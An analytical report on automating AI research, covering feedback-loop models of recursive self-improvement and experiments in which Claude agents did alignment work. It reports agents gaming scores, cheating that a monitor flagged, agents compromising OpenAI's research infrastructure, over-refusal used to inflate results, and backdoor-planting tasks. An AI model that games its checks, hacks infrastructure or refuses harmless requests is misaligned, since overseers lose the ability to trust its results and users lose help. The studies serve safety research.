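By this rough estimate, Mythos Preview would give better directions than the researchers more than half the time only if the researchers went wrong in more than 68% of moments. The estimate leaves out moments when the researcher's choice was neither clearly good nor clearly bad. The improvement from 51% to 64% in five months is evidence that models are getting better at research judgement, but the test does not support handing the decisions over to them.

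One objection to all these measurements is that choosing problems matters most in research, so an AI that cannot do this is only a capable assistant. Anthropic replies that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude does this well. Even if Claude never acquires good judgement, each researcher can direct far more work than before.

The amount of work each person directs is a good measure of a laboratory's speed but a weaker measure of its AI systems' autonomy, because people are still directing the work even if each directs ten times as much. However, each person then has less time for any one result.

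### Setting a goal without being able to check the result

People already struggle to keep up with checking AI's work. An expert told Der Spiegel (2026) that AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results, and the magazine reports that Anthropic's developers have to check AI-written code line by line. Anthropic calls human code review a new bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change. In a retrospective test, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

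If this continues, researchers may one day set goals and be unable to tell whether the AI achieved them. It isn't obvious whether they would still be directing the work.

People who set the goals of AI research still direct it in one sense, even if they don't understand the technical work. A hospital director can order a new wing without understanding the structural calculations, and the decision to build it is still the director's. The choice of goal also affects the research that follows, since agents that have to reduce deception will run different experiments from agents that have to raise a mathematics score. On the *ZGCM-1* scale, AI counts as less than fully autonomous as long as people define its objectives.

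But the hospital director depends on other people's checks. A second firm reviews the calculations, inspectors visit the site, and bad work may show up as cracks in the walls. Without any of these, the director would have only the builder's word and would not find out if the builder misunderstood the order or used cheap concrete. The director would then have no control over what the hospital got, despite having decided what to ask for.

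A person can direct work without checking it personally, as long as someone or something else can check it reliably. Chen, Wang and Qu rank the possible checks by strength, from formal verifiers such as proof checkers down to a model's assessment of itself, and observe that self-improvement has worked best with the stronger checks. In Anthropic's speed test, a manager who couldn't follow a line of Claude's code could still direct the work by timing the program and running the correctness checks. But a manager who asked Claude whether a new model had hidden goals would have no comparable way to test the answer.

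Errors can get through even in mathematics, where checks are strong. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, including formal versions of many proofs. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI. People found the mistakes and acted on them, as they should when directing AI research, but the episode also shows how much checking a sudden increase in that research could require.

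Checking a random sample would reduce the burden. If a fraction f of the results are faulty and a reviewer examines k of them, the chance of finding at least one fault is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If one result in a hundred is faulty, a random sample of a hundred has about a 63% chance of including at least one faulty result. The reviewer must still recognise the fault, so a larger sample won't help if the AI makes a kind of mistake that people consistently overlook. Using a second copy of the same model as a reviewer may not help much either, because it may miss the same mistakes.

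People might also keep the final approval, but their approval is only as useful as the information they base it on. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy. People could make that decision because they had found out about the problem. Someone who approves whatever an AI recommends, with no other information, is performing the last step only as a formality.

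Chen, Wang and Qu divide the task of setting research directions into verifying whether a direction worked and choosing what deserves evaluation. A person who sets goals but cannot check results still makes a real contribution by doing the second, but directs the work only to the extent that a check the AI does not control would reveal a failure. If people lose the ability to judge the results, the loop can therefore close without AI ever choosing its own goals. A scale based only on who sets the objective would not register this change.

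By this criterion, the four cases come out as follows:

- **Case A**, a researcher using a coding assistant in a safety experiment, is assistance even if AI writes all the code, because the researcher sets the goal and judges the result.
- **Case B**, agents running an alignment project on small models, is autonomous in proposing ideas and running experiments, but people still direct it because they chose the problem and the benchmarks and can audit the outcome.
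- **Case C**, a model writing the data that aligns a stronger successor, remains under human direction only while people can test the successor without relying on the older model's judgement.
- **Case D**, an AI designing and training a more capable successor with no human involved, is fully autonomous because AI performs all six steps.

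## When improvement feeds on itself

Improvement is recursive when the result of one round makes the next round more productive. How fast AI develops depends on how much more productive each round becomes, not only on how many humans take part. Even if an AI did all the work of building its successor, progress could still slow down, with each new model improving on the last by a smaller amount until the gains were too small to notice.

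### Gains that lead to further gains

Suppose a laboratory makes its AI 1% better at AI research. With the better AI, it finds a further improvement that it would otherwise have missed, and then another. If each gain is g times as large as the one before, all the gains together come to

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

times the first one, provided that g is below 1. If g is 0.5, the laboratory ends up with a gain of 2%, and if g is 0.8, with 5%. At g = 1, every round adds another 1%, so the total never settles. Above 1, each gain is larger than the last.

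Feedback below 1 can still matter a great deal, since at 0.8 every good idea is worth five times as much as it would be alone. But the gains die out unless something outside the loop, such as better chips or more researchers, keeps supplying new ones. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "recursive self-improvement" for both kinds of loop, including those whose gains die out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids the term in its models because people use it inconsistently. It instead examines whether there is "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress while human labour and computing power stay fixed.

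The sum above leaves out time. Ord calls the time one round of the loop takes the generation time, and shows that it determines how extreme the growth can get. If every round takes a year, capability can grow very fast but can't become infinite by a particular date, however large the gains. It could do so only if the rounds also got shorter. If the first took a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on, infinitely many rounds would fit into two years. No real laboratory could keep this up, and Ord expects the fastest period of growth to end when developers can't shorten the rounds any further.

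### When research gets harder

The simple model also keeps g fixed, although developers tend to find the easiest improvements first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which helped but which a developer can do only once.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the contest between AI getting better at research and research getting harder. If x is AI's capability at research, it grows at the rate

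dx/dt = r · f(x) · e^Φ.

Here r is the basic pace of research, which rises with money and staff. The function f(x) falls as capability rises, because the remaining improvements are harder to find. The last factor, e^Φ, is the boost from AI. It depends on how capable AI was a time τ ago, since a new model can't help until developers have trained, tested and deployed it.

Whether a small gain grows or fades depends on three quantities:

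- a is how strongly a rise in AI's research capability could raise the productivity of later research.
- χ is the share of that potential which survives testing, integration and training and reaches the next model.
- σ is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises.

Burtsev combines them in a "recursive reproduction number",

R = χa/σ,

which resembles the number epidemiologists use for how many people each infected person infects. To see where it comes from, take a small extra gain ξ on top of the expected progress. If v is the current speed of progress, the extra gain changes at the rate

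dξ/dt = −vσ · ξ(t) + vχa · ξ(t − τ).

The first term is the loss from having moved on to harder problems, and the second is the delayed benefit of better AI. The gain grows if χa is larger than σ, so that R is above 1, and fades if R is below 1. Since v multiplies both terms, a bigger budget can make research faster without changing whether the gain grows or fades. Even at very high speed, the gain can grow at most R-fold in each period τ. In that limit, Burtsev's model becomes the simple one, with R in place of g.

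A loop can also cross the threshold and later fall back. In Burtsev's simulations, capability x starts at 0 and has a ceiling of 1, and σ = 2/(1 − x), so research gets harder without limit as x approaches 1. The share χ starts at one half and rises towards 1 as AI improves. With a = 3, R starts at 0.75, peaks at about 1.06 and falls back to about 0.75 by the time x reaches 0.5. Burtsev uses x = 0.5 to represent artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broad human-level competence, and x = 0.8 to represent superintelligence.

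| a | Highest R | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the 24 years to match expert surveys and nobody has measured a, χ or σ. They are useful because they show that the threshold is less dramatic than it sounds. With a = 0.5, the loop never comes close to sustaining itself, but superintelligence still arrives about 22 years earlier than with no feedback. With a = 3, R is above 1 only briefly, and the change would be hard to notice at the time.

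Fast progress is therefore weak evidence that a loop sustains itself. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each year computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on it 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms 3-fold. Together, these increase effective computing power about 11-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of that growth comes from cheaper computing power and higher spending, not from the kind of research in Burtsev's loop.

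The threshold doesn't depend directly on human involvement either. Burtsev calls χ "operational closure", but it is not the share of steps that run without a human. So χ can be high even when people review AI's work, if they do it quickly and well, and it is low when an autonomous system's work fails its tests.

The loop can also span more than one company. Suppose each gain at either of two laboratories leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same laboratory and 0.4 times as large at the other. Each laboratory alone is below the threshold, but their combined gain in each round is 1.1 times that of the round before. Measuring feedback separately at Anthropic and OpenAI could miss such a loop.

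### Returns to research effort

Economists usually begin with ideas getting harder to find. In the standard equation, which Ord adapts to AI, algorithms of efficiency A improve at the rate

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β),

where L is the amount of research labour and δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is at most 1, since researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is above 0 and measures how much harder ideas get to find.

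With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows down. But if AI does the research, the labour supply is computing power multiplied by efficiency, L = CA, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β).

Growth now speeds up if the return to research, λ/β, is above 1. In that case, each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles efficiency. The same chips can then run more than twice as many AI researchers, enough to achieve the next, harder doubling.

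Tadepalli objects that this assumes enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, as if enough first-year students could do the work of the researcher who led OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, the amount of research a chip can do on tasks AI has already mastered, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Improving efficiency alone leaves a huge AI workforce held up by tasks only humans can do, while improving capability alone spreads a fixed workforce over more tasks. Progress takes off only if the returns on both are above 1.

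The estimated return on capability is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), and the estimated return on efficiency is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). The efficiency estimate is the yearly growth of efficiency (0.92 on a logarithmic scale) divided by the growth of research staff (0.86). Both returns were above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the simulations only combine the ranges found in noisy published data.

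Most of the uncertainty comes from estimates of how fast efficiency is growing. Tadepalli's four sources give rates from 0.09 to 1.17 per year, again on a logarithmic scale. Earlier studies of the return also disagree, with central estimates including 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. These data are too uncertain to show whether the true return is above or below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues add a question about the present, namely how much today's AI contributes to research. Their condition is that

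(return to research) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (better AI from more efficient algorithms) > 1.

They put the return to research at about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to that score, so the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to Opus 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15%.

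The best available figure is lower. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025, when Claude Code came out, and Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's researchers became four times as productive over that time, as they estimated in the company's survey, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. The product is then about 0.6, well below 1. In the simple model, a g of 0.6 would multiply each gain by 2.5.

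The two papers' results, 49% and 0.6, conflict less than they appear to. Tadepalli asks what happens in the long run if AI keeps taking over research tasks at recent rates, while Cunningham and colleagues measure a loop in which people still do much of the work. Both put the return to research close to 1. The 0.6 is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect each new point to help more than the last. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the link from better models to faster algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

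### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a job makes the rest of it matter more. Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, states that if a share p of the work goes s times faster, the whole job goes

1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose a research project takes ten days and AI does nine days' worth of the work ten times faster. Those nine days shrink to 0.9, but the tenth remains, so the project takes 1.9 days and goes about 5.3 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would take a day, so it could never go more than 10 times faster.

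Anthropic sees this pattern in its own work. Besides the bottleneck in code review, its staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

If humans kept doing a fixed share of the research, the loop would eventually stop, because a better AI could no longer speed up research much. But the share can shrink. Tadepalli estimates that AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work each time the length of the tasks it can complete doubles. One such doubling would reduce a human share of 10% to 4% and raise the maximum speedup from 10 times to 25 times.

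Amdahl's law also assumes that more of one kind of work can't make up for a shortage of another. In practice, a laboratory short of good research ideas might run more experiments. Tadepalli's main estimate allows for some of this substitution, which raises the limit with 90% of tasks automated from 10 to about 370. So large a difference is a reason to distrust any precise figure for how much the tasks left to humans slow research. But even with no substitution, Tadepalli's other figures would give a return on capability of about 1.35, so the conclusion that efficiency is the tighter limit still holds.

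### Whether computing power limits the loop

AI systems that do research need computing power to think and to run experiments. If testing an idea requires a large training run, a million extra AI researchers would mostly wait for chips. But they might design better experiments, drop bad ideas earlier and learn more from small models.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to settle this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution from how each company's mix of staff and computing power changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. The elasticity is above 1 if labour can readily replace computing power and below 1 if research needs both.

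Two versions of the analysis gave opposite answers. The first measured raw computing power and found an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour could easily replace it. In the second, which measured how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best model, the elasticity was about zero, so extra labour would achieve nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because a unit of computing power became much cheaper, while the largest models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale became more expensive.

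In the second version, a software-only loop almost certainly fizzles out. It could take off only if new ideas made further ideas so much easier to find that a fixed number of human researchers would also have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The second version seems closer to how frontier research works. Its control for model size also changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing power were the right measure. But its data are worse, because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used one-third as much computing power for research as for training, every year. If the true ratio changed over time, the estimate could be badly wrong.

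The best other evidence for a limit is a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, cited by Tadepalli, of how training algorithms became thousands of times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Nearly all of the gain came from changes that help more as training runs get larger, and only a 2.6-fold gain was independent of size. Better algorithms might therefore do little for a company that could no longer enlarge its training runs. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. With fixed computing power, they would have had more reason to look for other kinds.

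On the other side, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI labour has become much more valuable to research. A company probably wouldn't have moved so much computing power to AI workers if they were all waiting for experiments. But the starting share may have been tiny, and although the shift shows that more AI labour was worth having in 2026, it doesn't show that adding more would still be worthwhile at a thousand times the amount.

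This evidence is too weak to show that limited computing power would stop the loop, but it is a good reason to lower the odds of a takeoff from software alone. Tadepalli's model, for instance, leaves out experiments, so its 49% is probably too high if experiments are a serious constraint.

In reality, computing power is also growing. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips, and this economic loop can continue where the software loop would stall. But it is slower, because companies have to build data centres and find electricity for them. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

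### Where safety work enters

An alignment result adds to the capability loop only if it makes the next model better at AI research or lets developers start using a model sooner. A method that stops a model from explaining how to make a weapon would normally do neither, unless developers were delaying the model's release until they had that fix.

In Burtsev's formula, alignment could make a model more useful for research by raising χ, the share of AI's potential that reaches the next model. Agents that fake results or quietly rewrite tests produce work that researchers have to discard or repeat. If a = 3, σ = 2 and χ = 0.5, R is 0.75. If better alignment made the agents' work reliable enough to raise χ to 0.7, R would rise to 1.05 and the loop would pass the threshold, even though the agents were no cleverer. Whether alignment methods often have this effect is an empirical question.

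Earlier use shortens the delay τ, and so each round, but it can't push a loop past the threshold because it leaves R unchanged. Safety work can also lengthen τ by extending the testing done before use.

Alignment research may also form a feedback loop. *AI for AI safety* distinguishes the capabilities feedback loop from a safety feedback loop, which depends on safe access to increasingly capable models. A well-aligned model is less likely to mislead the people it works for, so they can trust more of its alignment research and use that research to align the next model better. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* considers a case where developers can use AI labour for capabilities but not for safety. Capability research could then speed up enormously while safety research lagged behind. It is uncertain whether the safety loop could keep pace, and none of the estimates above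 measures this.

These hypothetical numbers illustrate how the two loops might interact. One point is a 1% rise in the productivity of capability or safety research. In the next round, each point of capability leads to 0.6 points of capability and 0.2 of safety, because a more capable model is also somewhat better at alignment research. Each point of safety leads to 0.5 points of safety and 0.2 of capability, because researchers waste less time on unreliable work. The example begins when an alignment team makes a discovery worth one point of safety.

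| Round | Safety gain | Capability gain |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Total over all rounds | 2.50 | 1.25 |

By the third round, a discovery purely about safety is adding as much to capability as to safety. Still, it speeds up the capability loop much less than a capability discovery would, since a discovery worth one point of capability would eventually have added about 3.1 points to capability. If safety gains did nothing for capability, the safety discovery would eventually add 2 points to safety and none to capability.

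Strong links between the loops can also make the totals grow without limit, even if each loop would settle by itself. This would happen if each point in one loop led to 0.45 points in the other instead of 0.2. Alignment research could therefore help sustain an acceleration that capability research could not sustain alone.

On this account, the four cases come out as follows:

- Case A, a researcher using a coding assistant in a safety experiment, joins a loop only if the result later improves a model that does research or brings forward its use.
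- Case B, agents running an alignment project on small models, joins one only if the method also works on the models that do research, and Anthropic's April result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.
- Case C, a model writing the data that aligns a stronger successor, feeds the safety loop if the successor becomes better at alignment research, and the capability loop if it becomes better at AI research or goes into use sooner.
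- Case D, an AI building a more capable successor alone, closes the capability loop if the successor is better at AI research, but the acceleration sustains itself only if each gain leads to a larger one.

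## What AI systems have done in alignment research

A safety feedback loop can start only if AI systems do useful alignment research. AI companies were planning for AI systems to do this research before any model could run an experiment by itself.

### OpenAI's plans of 2022 and 2023

*Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022) set out OpenAI's plan to build an AI system aligned well enough to "help us solve all other alignment problems". OpenAI assumed that judging alignment research is much easier than producing it, so human researchers would gradually move from doing the research to reviewing research done by AI.

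In mid-2023 OpenAI formed a Superalignment team and gave it four years to solve alignment for superintelligent AI. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They planned to build a trustworthy alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to solve the rest of the problem, according to the introduction to AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details automated approach to supervising AI models* (2023) reported when the team's first paper came out that December.

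"Weak-to-Strong Generalization", a paper from OpenAI's Superalignment team, introduced weak-to-strong supervision, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker one's judgements. The team aimed to build an automated alignment researcher, but had not done so when OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. Leike joined Anthropic and two years later co-wrote a study in which AI agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision.

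### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

People may one day have to supervise models that are more capable than they are. Researchers can't test this directly yet, so they use a small model in place of the people and a larger one in place of the future AI. The small model labels training examples, some of them incorrectly, and the larger model learns from those labels. If the larger model copies the small one, it learns the mistakes too. Ideally, it would use its earlier training to outperform the small model.

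Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), gave this problem to Claude. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W).

S is the student's score after learning from the weak teacher, W is the teacher's score, and C is the student's score after learning from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and a student that learns from correct labels is right 80% of the time. A student that learns from the teacher and reaches 65% has recovered a quarter of the gap, so its PGR is 0.25.

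Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, then worked on the problem in parallel. Each had an isolated workspace, some basic training code and a vague suggestion about where to start, such as giving some training examples more weight than others. The agents chose their own hypotheses and experiments, posted their findings to a shared forum and built on each other's code. They had no access to the correct labels, so they sent their predictions to a server, which returned a score.

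After five days and 800 hours of combined work, the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.97. The project cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Another of their methods estimated how likely the teacher was to be wrong about each example, partly from the student's first guess. It trained the student on the corrected labels, then repeated the process with the improved student's guesses, and achieved a PGR of 0.78. A different method kept only the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the way the student already grouped similar texts, and achieved a PGR of 0.75. Wen and colleagues had expected many of the successful approaches to fail.

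The agents had advantages in the comparison with people. If the two authors worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' time, and they tuned existing methods instead of looking for new ones. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked to the test that produced the final score, so some of their 0.97 may come from fitting that particular test. A few agents found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. The authors had not predicted these tricks and disqualified the entries they caught.

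As a better test, Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to new domains, mathematics and code, changing only the settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in code, which was still double the human result. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in code. It depended heavily on the student's first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

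The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one with a PGR of 0.78, so it is unclear how the method with a PGR of 0.97 would do at that scale. The tested method needs the student to have fairly clear preferences before training, and on Anthropic's data those preferences were too weak to correct the teacher's labels. Wen and colleagues tried only a simple way of drawing them out and suspect that a better one might have worked. Even so, the agents had mostly found methods that suited the particular models and data they worked with.

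Without the vague starting suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still reached almost three times the human PGR. More detailed guidance also made results worse. When the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents rushed into full experiments instead of first checking a doubtful assumption with a small test.

### Repairing ten known failures

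In August 2026, Chen and colleagues had AI agents try to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small open models. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. The table gives the best result for each.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
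| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
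| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

"Gap closed" is similar to the PGR, but measures progress towards a perfect score of 1. For each benchmark, it is

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on the three to five benchmarks for that failure. For k benchmarks, this is the k-th root of the product of the k shares. An agent had to improve on every benchmark to score above 0. For example, a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores 0, although the ordinary average would be 60%.

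Methods also had to pass a capability check with 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 tests of instruction-following. A method failed if, on any of the three sets, the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's. This rule catches large losses but can miss moderate ones. If a model answers 60% of the general-knowledge questions correctly, the interval extends about 5.5 points either way, so the model could lose around ten points and still pass.

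The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on benchmark data, and a monitoring model read their code before each run. Each agent had to write a short paper explaining its method before seeing the result, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards.

For all ten failures, the model trained with the top method did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The trained models behaved better on almost every failure in conversations simulated by the auditing tool Petri.

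But a higher benchmark score did not always mean better behaviour in those conversations. Petri rated deception from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a model trained with a method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4, and one trained with the winning method scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Searching beyond the mid-ranked method therefore added little or no improvement. Chen and colleagues tested only two failures this way, so the pattern may not hold for others.

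#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people, covering seven of the ten failures. The participants had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a participant.

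The people, however, never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents had roughly 150 scored attempts per failure. A method scored 0 if even one benchmark did not improve or if it failed the capability check, so one wrong guess could give a promising idea a 0. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above 0.

Trying more methods also inflates the highest score by chance. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by measurement noise, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. With four methods, roughly the number of human ideas per failure, it would be about one standard deviation too high.

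The size of the agents' advantage also depends on whether they are compared with the average human idea or the best one. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the human ideas closed 20% on average. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea. The study is good evidence that agents can search for methods quickly and cheaply, but it does not show that they would beat researchers who could also test and revise their ideas.

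The agents were not especially original either. Of their methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% used a technique published in 2023, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues had agents begin with one of the human ideas, they did about as well as agents that chose their own starting point. Agents may therefore not need an expert to choose it for them, but both groups had first read the same survey of published research. In a small test without internet access, having such a survey raised the sycophancy score from 20.7% to 29.4%, though each figure comes from a single run.

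Chen and colleagues also tried accepting only methods that another model judged novel. On power seeking, this matched the earlier benchmark score and made the model much safer in Petri's conversations. On sycophancy, it raised the benchmark score but worsened the model's behaviour in conversation.

#### Larger models and cheating

Because fixing one safety problem can worsen another, Chen and colleagues also had two teams of twelve agents work on ten problems at once for a week. On a combined score, the team training a 32-billion-parameter model closed 21.6% of the gap, and the team training a 72-billion-parameter model closed 38.7%, with little conflict between the problems.

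The main conflict was with helpfulness. On the smaller model, one attempt reached 48.0%, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse more harmless requests. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections on that model. Without this check, the agents would have appeared more than twice as successful by making the model less useful.

In the single-failure runs, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating, and none of these became a reported result. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, which still tended to reveal what they were doing. Anthropic warns that this may not be true of future models.

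The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The title of the later web version drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The narrower title fits the evidence better, because people had already defined every failure and built ways to measure it.

### A weaker model aligns a stronger one

In most of these experiments, a strong model worked on much weaker ones. In Case C, Chen and colleagues reversed this by asking Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, to repair an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. The checkpoint had already learned from some alignment-related examples but had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training.

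Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures together. To limit the resources each attempt used, Chen and colleagues let it create training data but not change the training method. They scored the results with Petri and applied the same limits on refusals and test awareness as for other large models. They rejected any attempt that made one of the failures significantly worse.

Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the safety gap, using around 2,400 training examples from simple templates and public datasets. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

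Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. That comparison is generous, since production training has to deal with much more than these ten failures. The measurement also favours Sonnet 5, which used the Petri score to decide what to try next. The 65% is the best score it found, and a fresh audit might have given a lower figure. In the single-failure experiments, Petri played no part in choosing the winning method.

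Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements in any of their experiments would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This matters for case C because a developer would normally want to keep training the model for coding and other work. A difference of two index points is also small compared with the gap between people and a superintelligent AI. The experiment is still the most direct evidence so far that a model can do a useful part of the alignment work on a more capable one, but it is weak evidence that the resulting model would be safe to release.

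### A safety loop that stops

None of these experiments used the newly aligned model to align another one. ReSI, a system that Zheng and colleagues published in October 2026, comes closer to a loop because it repeatedly attacks and retrains the same model. But GPT-4o, the 2024 OpenAI model that directs the research, stays the same throughout.

In each round, ReSI pairs three automated attack methods with three ways of training against them and runs a small trial of every combination, usually with 512 successful attacks. Up to two combinations go on to full training. GPT-4o helps propose and refine the training recipes, but it chooses from operations that people have already defined. For example, if the model being trained starts refusing harmless requests, ReSI can add harmless examples that resemble the attacks.

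The loop ends when no new version passes ReSI's checks for safety and usefulness. For all four models in the study, this happened after one to three successful rounds. The table breaks down the average fall in successful X-Teaming attacks by model.

| Model | Successful rounds | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2 | 80.5% | 17.0% |
| Ministral | 2 | 100% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 98.7% | 37.7% |
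| Safin | 1 | 64.8% | 43.4% |

ReSI did much better than A3, an earlier automated agent from Anthropic, which left an average attack success rate of 68.9% on the same four models. On Qwen, ReSI did exactly as well against X-Teaming as MAGIC, a more conventional method in which an attacking model and a defending model train against each other. But Qwen answered 98.8% of harmless test requests after ReSI and only 92.0% after MAGIC. However, ReSI lowered Ministral's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 71.2% to 66.2%.

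These improvements are large, but they did not compound for long. Zheng and colleagues suggest letting the system update its repair techniques between rounds, so that the research process would improve along with the model.

Other automated work has focused on finding weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues cite GPT-Red, a system that trains by playing against itself and found prompt-injection vulnerabilities in GPT models up to GPT-5.5. People or other systems still have to fix such vulnerabilities.

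### Problems without a good score

Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, tried automating alignment research on less tidy problems. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects in which four to six Claude agents worked together, typically for about 16 hours, and produced up to a couple of hundred submissions.

In one project, AI agents taught a model sets of artificial concepts without making it less coherent. Their scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought every agent had done valuable work. A later look at the logs showed that some agents had spent part of their time gaming the score.

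In another project, agents had to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) that would survive further training. The scoring was mistakenly so easy that the first methods achieved the maximum. This helped the project, because the agents then designed harder tests for themselves and eventually found a method that worked. When the researchers repeated the project, a new group of agents did much the same.

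In the most open-ended task, agents had to collect evidence that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions and write a blog post arguing this. Language models judged the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed, because the agents were mostly trying to get a better score for the same text. People intervened three times, but the agents soon went back to doing this each time.

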